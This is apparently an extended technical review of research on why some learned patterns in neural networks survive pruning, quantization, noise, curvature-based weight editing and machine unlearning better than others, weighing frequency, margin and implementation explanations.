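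A model's capacity for useful facts also depends on the rest of its training data. When seven eighths of the training text described people who almost never recurred, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times each fell by a factor of 20. Raising the number of exposures to 1,000 offset most of this loss, leaving capacity 1.3 times lower than at 100 exposures without the extra text. When the extra text instead repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, capacity did not fall. The loss evidently came from the constant supply of new facts rather than the volume of text.

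Other studies confirm that exposure count alone is a poor measure of support. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts the same number of times into 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of training data, and found that models memorized the texts less when trained on the larger amount. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), biographies that made up too small a share of the data remained hard to learn even with much longer training. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially as that share shrank.

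Allen-Zhu and Li also damaged their trained models by quantizing them. Reducing each weight from 16 bits to 8 had a negligible effect, even in full models. Reducing it to 4 bits cut the capacity from about 2 bits per weight to 0.7. They used only one quantization method and suggest that training with quantization in mind might preserve more capacity.

This result suggests that a full network has little redundancy. The researchers also mention, without giving details, that removing the last layer of a nearly full model can destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge. Under the implementation hypothesis, a full network would be fragile regardless of how often the facts had occurred. The result doesn't show whether frequent facts survive quantization better than rare ones, because every fact within each run had the same exposure count and the researchers don't compare how much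 models trained with 100 and 1,000 exposures lose.

### When a general rule replaces memorization

These experiments all concern facts or arbitrary associations. To study a broad pattern, researchers often use modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. With a divisor of 113, there are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. A network trained on some of these pairs can memorize the answers or learn a rule that also works for the rest. It often memorizes first and learns the rule much later, which researchers call grokking.

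*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) describes this as a competition between patterns learned at different speeds, in which training eventually favors a slowly learned pattern that generalizes well. Its model assumes that preference, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain it.

Their explanation depends on weight decay. To lower the loss, the network has to raise its scores for the right answers, which requires larger weights, while weight decay keeps shrinking them. Whichever computation produces higher scores from weights of a given size, memorization or the rule, therefore gradually replaces the other. Memorizing more sums requires larger weights, just as a table of sums gets longer with each new entry, while the rule, like a procedure for addition, requires the same weights however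 many sums there are. The network should therefore memorize small datasets and learn the rule on large ones, switching at some critical dataset size.

Varma and colleagues checked these requirements separately. They forced some networks to memorize by training them on random answers, and found that larger datasets did require larger weights for the same scores. In networks that had learned the rule, dataset size did not affect the weights required.

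The researchers then tested whether a network could lose the rule after learning it. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on only a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. The remaining sums all fit the rule, but the network lost it because memorizing so few answers had become more efficient.

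This is the clearest evidence so far that diversity has an effect of its own. The networks processed every sum in the subset at every step, so the exposure count was very high. They still lost the rule, because memorizing so few different sums was more efficient. In the linear version of the retention law, by contrast, enough repetitions of a single input can protect a pattern as well as many varied inputs can.

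The strength of the decay hardly affected how much accuracy the networks lost, although it made a large difference in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The two results are compatible. An arbitrary association has no substitute, so stronger decay only weakens it. In modular addition, decay acts on both the rule and the memorized answers, and the outcome depends on which makes better use of the weights.

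Another result provides some evidence for the support hypothesis. Networks trained first on every sum, then on only 800 to 1,000 of them, still answered about 70% of the remaining sums correctly. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 sums to reach the same accuracy. The networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss, so the full data had apparently taught them a better version of it, which they kept even when trained on too few sums to learn it from scratch. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept".

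Later work supports the importance of dataset size. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found a similar threshold in networks of about 12,000 weights. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) analyzed 297 runs in which grokking occurred and found that the time until the network generalized depended most steeply on the fraction of possible examples in the training data. Weight decay had the second-steepest effect, and doubling it shortened that time by about a third.

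The role of weight decay is less certain. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reported grokking only within a narrow range of decay rates, but *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reported it without weight decay and while the weights were growing. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged such cases and suspected that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay's, but weaker.

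*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the support hypothesis. After about ten million steps without weight decay, networks that had learned the rule stopped generalizing, even though their training data had never changed. The efficiency explanation doesn't cover this case because it depends on weight decay. The result shows that continued training on broad data doesn't always preserve a broad pattern.

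### Changing the data to change the computation

If patterns that explain more of the training data are harder to remove because the network computes them more robustly, changing the data should visibly change what forms inside the network. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried changing the data for a language model with three million weights. They targeted its induction circuit, a group of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that continues repeated sequences. For example, if "the cat" has already occurred, the circuit helps predict "cat" after a later "the".

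The researchers first estimated how slightly increasing each token's share of the training data would affect each attention head. This identified the tokens most closely connected to the circuit. Many of these tokens completed a sequence from earlier in the text. The researchers then trained new models with the loss on these tokens multiplied by zero, one, two or four, using four models for each setting.

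With a weighting of zero, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. With weightings of two and four, it formed earlier and its heads picked out repeated sequences more strongly. Models with the normal weighting typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weighting of four often had three. Support could plausibly produce robustness this way, since a model with three such heads might still continue sequences after losing one. But Wang and Murfet didn't remove any heads to test this, and the extra ones might depend on each other.

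In a second experiment, they influenced which of two rules a network learned. The task was to decide whether a string of parentheses was properly nested. The training data left out improperly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could also succeed just by counting. On the omitted strings, 100 networks trained on the original data had an average accuracy of 0.310, which means most had learned to count.

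The researchers predicted the effect of new data from how tightly each solution constrained the weights, since their theory holds that training favors the solution whose weights can vary more without raising the loss. They added strings that were correctly nested except for extra closing parentheses at the end. This tightened the constraints on the nesting solution but not on counting, and all 100 new networks learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.004. Other strings, with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, raised the average to 0.497. The researchers had intended to raise it by tightening the constraints on counting, but the strings loosened those on nesting instead.

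The first of these changes complicates the support hypothesis. Both rules handled the added strings correctly, so the nesting rule explained more data, but the strings also reduced how much its weights could vary. More support can therefore make a computation more sensitive to changes in its weights, at least when sensitivity is measured by the loss on the new data.

A pattern's robustness may also depend on how the network implements it, even when the data stay the same, as the implementation hypothesis predicts. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on modular addition with different learning rules. All the networks that generalized used the same algorithm, but they spread it over different numbers of neurons. One change to the learning rule increased the share of a layer's neurons involved from 60% to 99%, with similar accuracy. The paper describes the choice as a trade-off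 between robustness and how far the network can be compressed.

### The gap between retention and later damage

Most of these experiments trained networks far smaller than a practical language model on a single task. A rule for modular addition competes only with memorized sums, whereas arithmetic in a language model shares weights with thousands of other abilities. Wei and colleagues used models much closer to practical ones, but the patterns they inserted were particular texts and facts. Even training on test questions rarely improved performance on other questions from the same test. Their results therefore show how the number of exposures affects narrow patterns, but not how hard it is to remove a broad pattern from a large model.

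The experiments also mostly measured what the network had learned by the end of training, not what would survive later damage. In Gao and colleagues' network, rare associations finished with lower probabilities than common ones. None of these studies gave rare and common patterns equal margins and then damaged the network, so they can't distinguish the support hypothesis from the margin hypothesis.

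## Damaging the weights of trained models

Researchers can test robustness more directly by weakening the weights of a trained model, without retraining it, and seeing which abilities fail first. This method uses no new data, which could rebuild some patterns but not others.

These experiments take little enough compute to run on language models of practical size. But most of them compare abilities that differ in far more than how much of the training data supports them, and some kinds of damage spare common patterns by design.

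### Kinds of damage

Random noise is the least selective kind, since it changes every weight regardless of what the weight does.

The simplest form of pruning removes the smallest weights. SparseGPT, a newer method, runs sample text through the model and removes weights while changing each layer's output as little as possible. Other methods remove whole layers.

Quantizing a model to four bits leaves 16 possible values for each weight, and two bits leaves four. GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, uses sample text to keep each layer's output close to the original.

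Curvature-based editing is the most selective method. It estimates which parts of the weights matter least to the average loss on sample text and deletes them.

Any method that uses sample text to choose which weights to remove tends to preserve whatever is common in that text. Suppose a weight is needed only to recall one obscure date. Setting it to zero hardly changes the average output, so the method will probably remove it, even if the model assigned the date a very high probability. The early loss of rare facts is therefore better evidence for the support hypothesis when random noise causes it than when such a method does.

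### Early pruning studies

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, showed that pruning can harm some classes much more than others while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, and removing 90% lowered it to 72.6%. At 90% pruning, 637 of the classes lost significantly more or less accuracy than the average. Quantizing the weights to eight bits affected only 119 classes in this way.

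The researchers then examined the images that pruned networks usually classified differently from unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up about a tenth of the test images. Hooker and colleagues describe them as the long tail of less frequent examples, which would fit the support hypothesis. But they were also hard to classify. Unpruned networks got only 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. Human reviewers judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label and that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab. Both figures were about 9% for other images. The networks probably had low confidence on many of the affected images even without pruning, so the margin hypothesis explains the result just as well. The pruning also took place gradually during training, so the networks could adapt to it.

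In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used SparseGPT to prune trained language models with 13 to 33 billion weights. They measured what share of the weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original level. For trivia questions answered from memory, the limit was about 30%. When the prompt included a text containing the answer, it was 50% to 60%, depending on the question set. When the text gave an invented answer that contradicted what the models had learned, they could still follow the text with 70% of their weights removed. With 60% removed, they could still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt.

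Using information from the prompt is a very broad pattern because it helps to predict almost any text, while a single fact helps with very little, so the result agrees with the support hypothesis. But Jin and colleagues found the same difference between large and small models without pruning. The smaller models were much worse at recalling facts but nearly as good at using the prompt. Facts may take up more weights in total than the ability to use the prompt. If pruning destroys a tenth of a model's facts, accuracy on trivia falls by about a tenth, even if each surviving fact is as robust as the ability to copy an answer from the prompt. The study also didn't compare frequent facts with rare ones.

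### Editing weights by curvature

Merullo and colleagues designed their weight edit to stop models from reciting memorized text. Its side effects on other abilities provide some of the most detailed evidence on the support hypothesis.

The edit requires an estimate of the curvature in each direction in which the weights can move. An exact calculation is impractical. For one matrix of 4,000 by 11,000 weights, it would need a table with about two million billion entries. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces that table with two much smaller ones. The procedure for each weight matrix $W$ is as follows:

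1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model, and record the vector of activity $a$ that enters the matrix at each position.
2. At each position, draw a next token from the model's own predictions, calculate the loss on it, and record the gradient $g$ of that loss at the output of the matrix.
3. Average the products of the entries of $a$ with one another to get a matrix $A$, and do the same with $g$ to get $G$. The exact curvature depends on the average of all four-way products of two entries from $a$ and two from $g$. K-FAC assumes that the two averages can be taken separately and then multiplied:

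$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

4. Find the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$. Each pair defines one component of the weight matrix, $u_i v_j^\top$, whose estimated curvature is $\lambda_i \mu_j$.
5. Rank the components by curvature, keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest:

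$$W' = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\, \text{kept}} (u_i^\top W v_j)\; u_i v_j^\top$$

Earlier research had found that the loss is especially sharply curved around memorized examples. But components that serve only particular memorized passages should have low curvature on average, because they matter for so few tokens. Suppose that a component matters for only one token in 100,000, and that its curvature there is 1,000. Its average curvature is 0.01, which is a hundredth of the average for a component with a curvature of 1 on every token. To remove memorized passages, it should therefore be better to delete components with low average curvature than those with high.

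Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights and 32 layers. In each of layers 23, 24 and 25, they edited two matrices (the "gate" and "up" projections) in the part of the layer that processes each position separately, keeping 60% of the total curvature. They chose these settings by searching for a combination that suppressed memorized text with little harm to general performance.

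The edited model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93–99% on open-book questions, where the prompt contains the answer. It kept 74–86% on closed-book questions, which require facts from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics. It could still recite only 3–16% of the memorized text. The table gives some individual results and those of Balanced Subnet, an earlier method that learns which individual weights to remove by training on examples of memorized text.

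| Task | Accuracy before | Share kept after curvature edit | Share kept after Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 106% | 99% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.3% | 99% | 99% |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0% | 95% | 93% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 83% | 98% |
| Grade-school word problems | 67.5% | 66% | 90% |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 63% | 73% |
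| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 40% | 93% |
| Reciting memorized web text | 99.9% | 3% | 6% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16% | 60% |

Multistep arithmetic and counting, the usual examples of deep patterns, fell even further than the range for mathematics suggests.

The abilities a model loses depend on how its weights are damaged. The curvature edit and Balanced Subnet both nearly eliminated the recitation of web text, and they worsened general text prediction by similar amounts (perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8 and 23.6, respectively). Both edits also harmed counting, but only one badly harmed arithmetic.

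One word problem shows how specific the damage could be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models gave the same reasoning, word for word, until the final sum. Both correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse 160, and wrote the total as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then answered 260, but the edited one answered 220. Not all of the edited model's answers matched the original's so closely, but the damage was also selective on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

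The researchers also tested 26 kinds of fact, such as the largest city of a country. Accuracy on the most frequent kinds changed by only a few percentage points, while accuracy on the rarest fell much further. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original level. The ranking by frequency is approximate because it comes from how an earlier OLMo model, trained on different data, represented each kind of fact. The researchers did not match the facts by margin either. A company's chief executive also changes more often than a country's largest city, so the training text may have given the model conflicting answers about chief executives.

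### How much of this follows from the method

The edit deletes the components that matter least to the average token, so abilities that rely on widely used components survive almost by definition. The high scores for logic and reading are therefore not independent evidence that broad patterns are robust. The result for frequent facts has the same problem, because a frequent fact contributes more to the average curvature, which makes the edit more likely to keep the components that fact depends on.

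The matrix $A$ is the second-moment matrix from the retention theory of Gao and colleagues, calculated for the inputs to one layer. According to that theory, forgetting during training weakens the directions with small eigenvalues most. The curvature edit deliberately removes many of the same directions. It can therefore show what the model uses them for, but not whether they would have failed first under random damage.

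The result for arithmetic is more informative, because nothing in the method required it. If arithmetic were a deep pattern, meaning one that uses components shared with much of the training data, the edit should have spared it. The researchers also measured how strongly different tasks activated each group of components. Two-digit sums, like memorized text, relied more on the low-curvature components than ordinary text did, while questions with a supporting passage relied on them less.

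Rarity alone may not explain why arithmetic was fragile. Expressions such as "not (True) and False" are probably less common in web text than sums, yet the edited model became slightly better at evaluating them. A model can keep an uncommon ability if it relies on components that many other tasks also use. But the edit changed only three layers, so it would also spare a narrow ability that depended mainly on other layers.

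Low curvature doesn't prove that the model had memorized the sums, either, since the deleted components might have formed a precise calculation. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, show how a similar edit can remove something useful and general. They analyzed a linear model whose inputs contain informative features and $d$ features that are pure noise. With $n$ training samples and $r$ informative features, the direction of an informative feature blends into the noise if its variance is below

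$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

where the noise features have a variance of 1. With 100 noise features and an $n - r$ of 400, for example, the threshold is 1.5. An informative feature with a variance of 1.3 would help to predict new samples, but deleting the low-curvature directions would remove part of it along with the noise.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that the outcome depends on the data used to calculate the curvature. They trained an image classifier on a dataset in which 10% of the images had wrong labels, which the network had to memorize. When they calculated the curvature from correctly labeled images only, the high-curvature directions across the whole network mainly supported correct classification. When they included wrongly labeled images, curvature no longer separated true labels from memorized ones across the whole network, although some separation remained within individual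 layers. By the same logic, an edit based on curvature calculated from text full of sums might leave a language model's arithmetic intact and damage something else. Low curvature in OLMo-2 means only that a component matters little for the mixture of text that Merullo and colleagues used.

Another of Bernstein and colleagues' experiments avoids most of this circularity. They added 500 images of random noise, with arbitrary labels, to 50,000 ordinary photographs, and trained a network until it classified all of them correctly. Then, for one image at a time, they deleted the directions to which the network's output for that image was most sensitive. The network was more likely to keep classifying the image correctly if it was a photograph than if it was noise, and the gap widened as they deleted more directions. Because they chose the directions separately for each image, this supports the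 idea that patterns shared by many samples are harder to remove. But the photographs may have had wider margins, which the experiment didn't control for.

### Whether small errors add up

Accuracy on word problems may exaggerate the damage to arithmetic because one wrong step usually makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will get five steps in a row right only 77% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to 59%. Recalling a fact usually takes only one step, so the same drop in accuracy per step would lower the score much less.

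This could account for the word problems in the OLMo-2 experiment. If they took five steps on average, keeping 66% of the original accuracy would mean keeping about 92% per step. That is more than the 74–86% the model kept for facts.

But compounding errors probably don't explain most of the drop on two-digit sums. The model saw five solved examples and then had to give each answer directly, without written steps, yet its performance still fell to within the 66–74% range for mathematics. If compounding were the main cause, single sums should have suffered much less than word problems. Some compounding is possible even here, because an answer such as 47 is wrong if either digit is wrong. But even if the digits failed independently, keeping 74% of two-digit answers would mean getting each digit right only 86% as often as before. The edited model also did well on logic problems that it solved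 in several written steps, so a long solution isn't enough to make an ability fragile.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran an even simpler test in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They gave models problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only which digit the model gave the highest probability, so errors could not carry over from one written step to the next. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still greatly reduced accuracy. Removing a quarter of the layers from models in three families reduced average accuracy to 29%, compared with 10% for guessing.

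Retraining recovered only part of what was lost. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a public model whose developers had removed half of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then retrained it on about 94 billion tokens. The original model solved 58% of these problems, and Minitron did far worse. The researchers treat this as only suggestive evidence because Minitron's developers used different methods and data.

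As in the sheep problem, a model with some layers removed set up the calculation for a word problem about eggs correctly but failed at the arithmetic. It correctly calculated that a farmer had 32 chickens, each laying six eggs a day, but then gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548.

Matching parentheses in computer code, another precise ability, suffered as well as arithmetic. Removing certain layers made models much more likely to leave parentheses unmatched, although matching them is useful in almost every program. The same models could usually still summarize news articles. The implementation hypothesis predicts these differences.

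The margin hypothesis also remains a possible explanation. The intact Llama model solved only 58% of the single-digit problems, so its confidence in many of its correct answers was presumably low.

### How the ranking changes with the amount of damage

*You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) tested models that contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The study reduced how many they could use. With six experts per token, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 97.5% of its original score on knowledge questions, which was less than it kept on mathematics and code. With two, it kept 60.4% on knowledge questions but 13.5% on mathematics and code. Under the heaviest damage, mathematics and code were the least robust abilities in eight of the nine models tested.

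So arithmetic-heavy tasks can be either more or less robust than facts, depending on how severe the damage is. The study suggests that errors compound over long answers, and the figures are consistent with this. Over five steps, 13.5% would correspond to 67% per step, which is higher than the 60.4% for knowledge questions. This makes long answers a poor way to compare patterns, even when everyone agrees on the amount of damage.

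Quantization gives a similar but weaker result. In *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 293 combinations of model and quantization settings. They grouped tasks into recalling facts, applying knowledge and reasoning, and fitted a formula in which the negative logarithm of accuracy (corrected for guessing) depends on a power of $\log_2 B$, where $B$ is the number of bits per weight. In the Qwen3 models, the exponent was −0.96 for recall and −1.36 for reasoning, so reasoning was more sensitive to lower precision.

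The difference between recall and reasoning is modest in practice. For a model with a corrected accuracy of 60% on both at four bits, the formula predicts about 53% for recall and 50% for reasoning at three bits. In the Llama-3 models, the exponents were almost equal (−1.60 and −1.65). The gap was much larger at two bits. The smallest models failed at every task, while Qwen3 models with at least four billion weights could still recall facts under favorable quantization settings but failed at reasoning under all settings.

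Some of these failures may not reflect a loss of knowledge or reasoning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) found that moderately pruned reasoning models often reached the right answer but then kept writing without finishing. Letting them write about four times as much recovered at most three more answers in each setting. A standard test would mark such a problem as unsolved, although the correct answer was already in the model's text.

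*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports something similar for facts. Before pruning, one model correctly said that the Azores were discovered around 1427. After pruning, it answered "the 15th century", which the test counted as wrong. But the first token of the original answer was still the third most likely, and the pruned model picked the right option when the question was multiple choice. The study describes such answers as demoted rather than erased, as the margin hypothesis predicts.

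### Longer training and sensitivity to noise

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining made models easier to damage, the opposite of what one might expect if more exposure makes patterns more robust. They trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, and then added random noise to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise raised its perplexity. Beyond a certain point, models that had trained longer were worse after the noise was added, although they were better before it. The same happened when the models were fine-tuned with a fixed step size.

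The researchers also saw signs of this in a larger model. Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B performed better when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. But after both versions were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the one with more pretraining was up to 3% worse at following instructions and more than 2% worse on several standard tests. OLMo-7B showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. A decline might appear with longer pretraining, but the study doesn't establish that.

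To explain the effect, Springer and colleagues analyzed a simple linear network that multiplies its input by two weight matrices. Such a network learns features one after another, starting with the strongest. Let $\sigma_n$ be the strength of the $n$-th feature, $d$ the number of inputs and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. Learning that feature changes the expected loss of the noisy network by at least

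$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

The formula combines two opposing effects. Without noise, learning the feature lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$. But representing the feature also takes larger weights, which amplify the noise and add $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ to the loss. If the feature is weak enough, learning it raises the loss overall.

For example, suppose $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, so $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$. A feature with a strength of 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 through noise, for a net reduction of 3. A feature with a strength of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 but adds 0.15 through noise, so a noisy network would have a lower loss without it. As training continues, the network learns weaker and weaker features, and the total harm from noise keeps growing.

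The effect doesn't contradict the support hypothesis in this model. Noise cancels a quarter of the benefit from the strong feature, but more than all of the benefit from the weak one. The strong feature also reduces the loss more, so it has more support as measured by total gain. Learning the weak feature gives noise something else to damage, but doesn't make the strong feature more fragile. However, the strong feature may be more robust because it is stronger, as the margin hypothesis predicts.

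This is also why we can't tell from the total loss which patterns became fragile. Suppose noise adds one unit of loss for each of ten patterns in a model. If the model later learns ten more that are equally sensitive, the same noise will add 20 units instead of 10, although the original patterns haven't changed. The added loss would also double if the original ten became twice as sensitive and the model learned nothing new. Springer and colleagues measured perplexity over all the web text in their noise experiments, so their results fit either possibility.

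*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the fragility mainly to developers gradually reducing the learning rate during pretraining, so longer training may not be the direct cause. In a direction with curvature $h$, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$. If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so the weights can't settle there. A lower learning rate therefore lets them settle in places with sharper curvature, where noise does more harm.

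Rofin and colleagues tested this by adding noise to versions of five language models saved at different points in pretraining. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, had a constant learning rate for most of their training. Their sensitivity to noise stayed about the same during that period, even as they processed more text, but rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall. In SmolLM3-3B, fine-tuning also started to cause much more forgetting at that point. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) likewise reports that curvature increases in large models when the learning rate falls.

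The learning rate may not be the whole explanation. In the small models that Springer and colleagues trained, the learning rate always fell to zero by the end, yet the models trained on more text were still more sensitive. Longer runs did include more steps at low learning rates, which might account for some of the difference. Rofin and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. In the two models with a constant learning rate, however, training on more text did not change the model's overall robustness to noise. Measuring the harm to frequent and rare patterns separately at each stage would show whether one group became more robust while the other became more fragile.

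## Further training and deliberate unlearning

Further training follows the gradients of new data, unlike random noise, so it can damage one pattern much more than another and rebuild those that still help the network fit the new data. For example, if a developer trains a language model on chemistry texts, nearly every sentence helps repair any damage to the model's grammar, but the texts do nothing to restore its knowledge of the capital of Aruba.

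Deliberate unlearning adds a push against a chosen pattern. Many methods minimize a sum of two losses:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[L_{\text{forget}}] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[L_{\text{retain}}]$$

The first term penalizes the model for still giving an unwanted answer. The second is the ordinary loss on material the model should keep, weighted by $\alpha$. For example, if the goal is to make the model forget a few capitals, the retained material might be questions about other capitals. The second term then protects the general skill of answering such questions, but not the targeted facts.

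### Unlearning frequent and rare facts

Frequent facts are harder to remove this way than rare ones. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, showed this first in small models whose training data they controlled. They generated biographies of 10,000 invented people and 60,000 questions and answers about them, then trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with 20 to 210 million weights. The training data included everyone's biography but the questions and answers for only half of the people. The biographies of one sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others.

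Before unlearning, the models could complete nearly all the biographies. They also correctly answered about 80% of the questions they had not trained on, with little difference between people who appeared often and people who appeared rarely. The researchers then used those questions to unlearn one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer. Their main method was gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to make the right answer less likely.

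In the smallest model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the prompt was the beginning of a biography, the model kept about 20 points more accuracy for the frequent people than for the rare ones. The order was the same in larger models and with SimNPO, a method that pushes against the right answer less as that answer becomes less likely.

The two groups started with similar accuracy, which makes this a better comparison than most. But ten times as much training probably made the models more confident about the frequent people, so the margin hypothesis could explain the result. The extra biographies also used newly drawn wordings, so the frequent people had moreVaried descriptions as well as more exposures. If varied wording gave the models several ways to retrieve an employer, unlearning the answer to one question might have left other ways intact.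 The support hypothesis predicts this kind of sturdier storage, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of a wider margin.

Krishnan and colleagues then studied real facts in OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data are public. They counted how often the two parts of each fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other. They sorted the facts into three groups by this count, unlearned either the rare or the frequent group, and used the middle group as the facts to retain.

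| Type of fact | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Wikipedia questions | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

When unlearning did similar harm to the model's other abilities, the model generally kept more of the frequent facts than the rare ones. The results for books were less consistent. The paper reports a gap after gradient ascent only in the answers the model generated, and after another method only in a true-or-false test.

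These counts are a rough measure of support. One of the "rare" facts, with a count of 128, is that William Shakespeare wrote *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, which is a common fact even though the full title may be rare. The groups also differ in more than frequency. OLMo was probably far more confident about Beijing, which occurred near "China" 28 million times, than about Oranjestad, which occurred near "Aruba" 44,000 times. The researchers expressed accuracy relative to its starting level, but this doesn't adjust for differences in confidence.

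How much a model seems to have forgotten depends heavily on the test. When OLMo stopped answering questions about frequent facts correctly, its performance at judging whether a proposed answer was true or false stayed at 99% or higher. Among the GPT-2 models, larger ones answered fewer of the targeted questions but completed more of the biographies. Unlearning also made OLMo worse at answering unrelated questions, though its scores on two multiple-choice tests barely changed. Some of the apparent forgetting was therefore a general loss of the ability to answer questions.

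Refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know," was an exception. In the GPT-2 models, biography accuracy stayed at or above 98% for both groups, so frequency made no visible difference. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models memorized the reply because it had not appeared in their earlier training data. In OLMo, refusal training affected rare capitals and rare Wikipedia facts more than frequent ones. OLMo's earlier training data presumably contained many examples of people saying "I don't know," which may be why the method worked differently.

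### Difficulty that frequency doesn't explain

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of several models on documents containing updated facts about places and other entities. The best predictor of whether a model learned or kept an update was how often the entity had occurred in the original pretraining data. The models learned almost nothing from updates about rare entities. They learned updates about frequent entities only briefly, and lost them as training continued.

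In a longer run, a model with one billion weights was trained on the documents for 100 passes. Its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, even though training continued on the same documents and its perplexity never rose. Under the simple model of reinforcement and forgetting, a fact that recurs at a steady rate should not disappear like this. Repeating the text evidently preserved the model's ability to predict it better than its ability to answer questions about it.

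Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, looked for the cause of difficulty inside the network. They used a standard set of facts about invented authors. First they ran an unlearning method five times and picked out the facts that it consistently removed and those that consistently survived. For each group they traced a circuit in the original model, meaning the connections between components that matter most for its answers. They then scored every other fact by how closely its own circuit resembled these two:

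$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

Here $s_E$ is the similarity to the easy circuit and $s_H$ is the similarity to the hard one. A fact with $s_E = 0.6$ and $s_H = 0.8$ would score $0.4/(0.4+0.2)$, or about 0.67, which puts it closer to the hard end.

The score predicted the outcome fairly well. Across four unlearning methods, the unlearning score averaged 57.8 out of 100 for the standard set of facts. The average was 14.1 points lower for facts chosen as hard and 3.3 points higher for facts chosen as easy. Removing the hard facts also did slightly more harm to what the model was supposed to keep. Text length didn't explain the scores (a correlation of −0.02).

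Many of the easy facts relied on the same small set of connections, mostly in the early and middle layers. The circuits for hard facts were more spread out and closer to the output. This fits the implementation hypothesis, since a fact that relies on many separate connections may survive the loss of a few. All the facts came from the same small dataset, so differences in exposure were probably minor.

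The result for shared connections fits poorly with the support hypothesis, which suggests that sharing should protect a pattern. But these connections were shared among the facts being removed. When a method unlearns many such facts together, their gradients add up in the same direction, as they do when training first builds a shared pattern. Connections shared with the retained material should instead make a pattern harder to remove. The experiment also doesn't prove that a circuit's shape makes unlearning difficult, because the researchers chose the two reference groups by how well unlearning had worked on them.

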